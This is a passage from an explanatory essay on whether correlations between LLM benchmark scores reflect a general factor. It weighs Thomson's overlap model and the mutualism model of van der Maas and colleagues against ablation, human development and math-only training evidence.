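The same reasoning could apply to AI. To answer a physics question, an LLM has to follow the instructions, recall some facts, calculate in several steps and give its answer in the right format. An arithmetic word problem needs most of these skills, and a programming task needs some. Even if how good a model was at one skill were unrelated to how good it was at the others, benchmark scores would correlate across models, and the first principal component would be large.

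The overlap would have to be considerable. If every benchmark uses the same fraction p of the bonds, the correlation between any two is p. The average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found would therefore require each test to draw on nearly three quarters of everything in which the models differ. That is plausible for their battery, which came mostly from one benchmark, but less so for Epoch AI's more varied set, where even benchmarks from different categories typically correlated at 0.68.

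Training text may add to the overlap, because one textbook can help with several benchmarks. But text that every model trained on can't by itself explain why some models score higher than others. And if some models had more text of every kind, their bonds would not be independent, and the real explanation would be scale.

### Disabling parts of a model

Researchers can disable part of an LLM, record which benchmark scores fall, and then restore that part. If the scores correlate because of one shared capacity in particular parts of the model, disabling those parts should lower every score. If they correlate because of overlap, disabling different parts should lower different combinations of scores, and the benchmarks that share the most parts should correlate most strongly across models.

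*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on six models and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers disabled the 0.1% of neurons most selective for it and measured the effect on each of the other 45 tasks. Performance fell mostly on tasks in the same domain, and this pattern was clearest for language neurons. Disabling them reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models still reasoned fairly well but made grammatical errors. Disabling the physical reasoning neurons instead led the models to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

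If tasks in different domains share so little, neither overlap nor a single capacity located in those neurons can explain why models that are good at one are usually good at the others. The result fits better with scale, or with developers improving many separate abilities at once. However, the experiment targeted selective neurons, so it would tend to miss any parts that all the tasks use.

Such parts do seem to exist. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that determine which earlier pieces of text a model uses at each step. In five models, disabling the five most important heads for a task badly damaged performance on that task and left general language ability largely intact. But some models also had a few "universal heads" that affected several tasks.

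*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, were among the important components for all six tasks studied. One of them concentrated on the part of the prompt that contained the problem. On addition problems, 34% of its attention went to the digits, and on a task that required tracking people, 47% went to their names. By Thomson's definition, something that contributes to every test is a general factor, but this head seems to help with reading the question, which is a much narrower ability than general intelligence.

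Even when two tasks share components, those components may not be the most important ones for either task. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of heads whose removal made a model's language resemble that of people with impairments such as aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows brain damage. The researchers searched separately on two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. In most comparisons, the two sets shared more heads than chance would predict. But in all seven cases with shared heads, disabling only those heads failed to reproduce the impairment on either task.

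The size of a drop in scores can also mislead about how many components a task uses. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing whole groups of components from two models almost always reduced scores on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K to 0%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, mostly fell by less than 6%. GSM8K may draw on more of the model, as a test with a high loading would in Thomson's account. But a calculation with several steps also fails if any one step fails, so scores could fall to zero even if the task used few components.

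These experiments all examine what tasks share within a model, but the first component comes from differences between models. A head that every task needs would add nothing to the correlations if it worked equally well in every model. A proper test of Thomson's account would measure how much each pair of benchmarks overlaps within many models and how much the shared parts vary in quality between models, then check whether these measurements predict the correlations between scores.

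## The mutualism model: correlation from abilities that help each other grow

In Thomson's model, scores correlate because different tests draw on the same components. But abilities that share no components could still correlate if each helped the others develop. In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, turned this idea into a mathematical model, which they named mutualism after the biological term for a relationship between species that benefits both.

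They began with lakes. Suppose biologists measure the water, plants and animals of several lakes, and the lakes that do well on one measure tend to do well on all of them. Factor analysis would then produce a general factor of lake quality. There might be a single cause behind it, but there doesn't have to be, because clean water supports plants and fish, and healthy plants help to keep the water clean. (Real lakes also contain predators and competitors, so their correlations would be less tidy.)

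Mental abilities may support each other in a similar way. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies make more efficient use of memory.

### The growth equation

The model describes how one person's abilities grow. If xᵢ is the current level of ability i, then

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ  (summing over every j except i)

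The left-hand side is how fast the ability is growing. The first term on the right is how fast it would grow on its own, where aᵢ is its growth rate and Kᵢ is its limit, which depends on resources such as the size and speed of the relevant brain systems. Without help from other abilities, it grows slowly at first, then faster, and levels off at Kᵢ.

The second term is the help from other abilities. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i, and the help increases as ability j develops. Growth rates and limits differ from person to person, but M is the same for everyone.

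Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero. Dividing them by aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ leaves

Kᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ = 0

so an ability's final level is its own limit plus the help it gets. In matrix form, with I as the identity matrix, the solution for all the abilities together is

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

Growth rates and starting levels do not appear in this solution, so they affect how fast a person develops but not the level the person ends up at. If the help is too strong, the abilities push one another up forever, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction", and the solution no longer applies.

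### Three simulated populations

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, under three sets of assumptions.

| Limits | Help between abilities | Correlations between final scores |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | About 0 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | None | About 0.5 |
| Independent | Every Mᵢⱼ = 0.05 | About 0.5 |

The second population resembles Spearman's theory, since a single resource could set all the limits. The third has no such resource, yet one factor still fitted its scores well, and all 16 abilities loaded highly on it.

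The third result is easy to check by hand. Each final score is xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05 × (the sum of the other 15 scores). Adding up all 16 of these equations shows that a person's total score is four times the total of their limits, ΣK. Substituting this back gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2ΣK) / 1.05

All the scores correlate because they all contain 0.2ΣK. If the limits are independent and have a variance of 1, then, leaving out the constant 1.05,

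variance of each score: 1.2² + 15 × 0.2² = 2.04

covariance of any two: 2 × 1.2 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.2² = 1.04

The correlation is therefore 1.04 / 2.04, or 0.51, and the first principal component accounts for about 54% of the variance.

Each link is weak, but together the links account for three quarters of a typical ability, since the average limit in the simulation was 3 and the average final score was 12. The correlation is sensitive to the strength of the links. By the same calculation, it would be 0.26 if every Mᵢⱼ were 0.04, and 0.87 if every Mᵢⱼ were 0.06. Above 0.067, the scores would never settle. So mutualism can produce correlations like those in human tests, but it doesn't explain why they are about that size.

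The simulation gave similar results when the links varied randomly in strength and about 5% of them were negative. When links were stronger within groups of abilities (0.08) than between them (0.02), it produced four correlated group factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

### Equal totals, different strengths

In this model, two people can have the same total score for different reasons. Suppose one person has a limit of 4 for a memory ability, another has a limit of 4 for a language ability, and all their other limits are 3. Both have a total score of 196, compared with 192 for someone whose limits are all 3. The first person's memory score is 13.1 instead of 12, and the other 15 scores rise slightly, to 12.2. The second person has the same advantage in language. Both would score above average on a general factor, but they have no particular strength in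 common.

In Thomson's bonds model, people with equal totals can also have different strengths, but improving a bond raises only the scores that depend on it. In the mutualism example, raising one ability's limit raises every score, and each of the other abilities gains a sixth as much as that one.

Mutualism also offers a good answer to the objection about brain damage. If one ability helped another develop, the second may no longer depend on the first, so an injury can impair one and spare the other even though they correlate across people. The same reasoning could explain why disabling an LLM's language neurons does little harm to its performance in other domains. The skills could have helped each other develop during training and still be separate in the finished model.

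### Evidence from people

If abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate as they develop, g should be weaker in young children. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, looked for this in data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor did become stronger up to the age of about 10, but only slightly, and much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in how many subtests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data failed to confirm mutualism, but acknowledged important limitations in the study.

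The result counts against a slow build-up of g during childhood, but the correlations could have formed before age 2.5. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants aged 7 and 12 months whose scores correlated much less than those of older children. They also showed that g can form very early in their model if every Mᵢⱼ is 0.065. With that value, however, the steady-state formula gives final correlations of 0.99, far higher than in real people.

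Even a clear increase in correlations with age would not have established mutualism, since correlations also increased during development in the simulation where abilities had correlated limits but did not help each other grow. In *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021) consider the evidence on changes with age ambiguous, although they favour mutualism.

A more direct approach is to follow the same people over time and see whether strength in one ability predicts improvement in another. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and on reasoning with visual patterns, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Among people with the same initial reasoning score, those with larger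 vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a standardised effect of 0.20). Better reasoning likewise predicted larger gains in vocabulary (0.14). A model in which each ability helped the other grow fitted the data much better than one in which only g changed.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found larger effects in 227 children aged 6 to 8, as the earlier study had predicted. The effect of vocabulary on reasoning gains was 0.33 in one year and 0.45 in the next. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports effects of 0.13 to 0.28 between ages 7 and 13, in a sample that included children with language disorders.

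But these effects may be a statistical artefact. Suppose two people get the same reasoning score, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Since the two abilities correlate, that person's reasoning is probably better than the score suggests, and because of regression to the mean, their next score will probably be higher even if neither person has learned anything. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, simulated people whose abilities never changed, and the method still showed one ability "improving" another.

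They then reanalysed the data on 14- to 25-year-olds. When they did not hold initial reasoning constant, vocabulary had almost no effect on reasoning gains (−0.02). They also ran the analysis backwards in time. If the effects were real, this should have reversed them, but they stayed slightly positive.

This is a serious problem for the 2017 result, though the abilities may still help each other. People with large vocabularies also tended to start with higher reasoning scores, which left them less room to improve. The study of younger children included a simulation in which the method almost always recognised data generated by a growing g. But the simulation doesn't cover the case Sorjonen and colleagues describe, in which two stable abilities correlate. To find out whether one ability helps another, researchers would have to improve the first and see whether the second improves too.

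### Training an LLM on mathematics alone

Researchers can do that with LLMs. Krakauer mentions mutualism as a possible source of g in people but does not test it on AI models. If mutualism applied to them, their abilities would help each other through what AI researchers call transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small model from Alibaba, only on mathematics problems, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives the percentage scores before and after training.

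| Benchmark | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
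| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false information) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all eight other scores, as mutualism would predict. Fine-tuning on the same problems improved mathematics nearly as much but lowered six of the eight. So the effect of one skill on another depends on how the model learns, whereas in the equation it is fixed for each pair of skills. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference between the two methods across more than 20 existing models.

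Some of the gains may not come from transfer between abilities. The model had no earlier training in following instructions, and its initial scores of about 10% on planning and conversation suggest that it often failed to give a usable answer. Learning to finish a problem and state the result would raise those scores without making the model better at planning. The gain in programming, from 29.7% to 40.6%, is more convincing evidence of transfer because the model started from a reasonable score. The experiment also tested only whether learning mathematics improves other skills, while mutualism requires programming and the other skills to improve mathematics in return.

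*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that transfer between human abilities is often weak and limited to related ones, but that weak links between only some abilities are enough to produce a positive manifold. These links do need to be mostly positive, however, and fine-tuning on mathematics mostly did harm.

### Do skills become more correlated during training?

Mutualism also predicts that correlations between LLMs' skills will grow during training. One could test this by training many models on different data and calculating the correlations across them at each stage, using the copies, called checkpoints, that developers often save at intervals.

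The existing evidence is less direct. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that models acquire skills in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81, and simple skills tended to appear before the complex ones that combine them. We would expect this if simple skills help complex ones develop, but mutualism also requires complex skills to help simple ones. A similar order also doesn't show whether models that are better at one skill are better at the rest.

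In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) measured correlations between benchmarks, but they compared models of different sizes instead of checkpoints. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, computer code and reference material. For each size, they checked whether the mixtures that raised one benchmark score also raised others in the same category. For science benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.24 in the small models and 0.50 in the larger ones. After fine-tuning, it was −0.19 in the small models and 0.17 in the larger ones.

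The increase fits mutualism, since the larger models also trained on more than four times as much text and had more room to develop. But the correlation would also increase if the small models were mostly guessing, because random guesses do not correlate. Early checkpoints would have the same problem, so a test of the prediction would have to exclude skills on which the models score no better than chance.

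Fan and colleagues also provide some evidence against mutualism. Benchmarks of common sense correlated negatively with one another on average at both model sizes, as did benchmarks of semantic understanding, so a training mixture that raised one score often lowered others in the same category. Models of the same size all trained on the same amount of text, so more of one kind meant less of another, and some competition between skills was likely. But if the skills strongly helped each other, the benefits should have outweighed this competition, at least within a category. With only nine mixtures, the individual correlations are imprecise.

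### Limits that rise together

The analogy with human development is weakest on limits. In the third simulation, each ability has its own independent limit. In an LLM, all the skills develop at once in the same parameters, mostly through training on a single objective, predicting the next piece of text. A larger model trained on more text has higher limits for nearly everything. That resembles the simulation with correlated limits, which produced a general factor without abilities helping each other. Since scale is already known to be a common cause of benchmark scores, mutualism isn't needed to explain why they correlate.

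Mutualism could still make the correlations stronger. If the limits in the 16-ability example correlated at only 0.1, and every Mᵢⱼ were 0.05, the final scores would correlate at 0.75, close to the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found across LLM benchmarks. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the example shows that small differences in scale could produce a large general factor if skills also helped each other. Kievit and colleagues think that early differences in people's general ability probably also grow as abilities reinforce one another.
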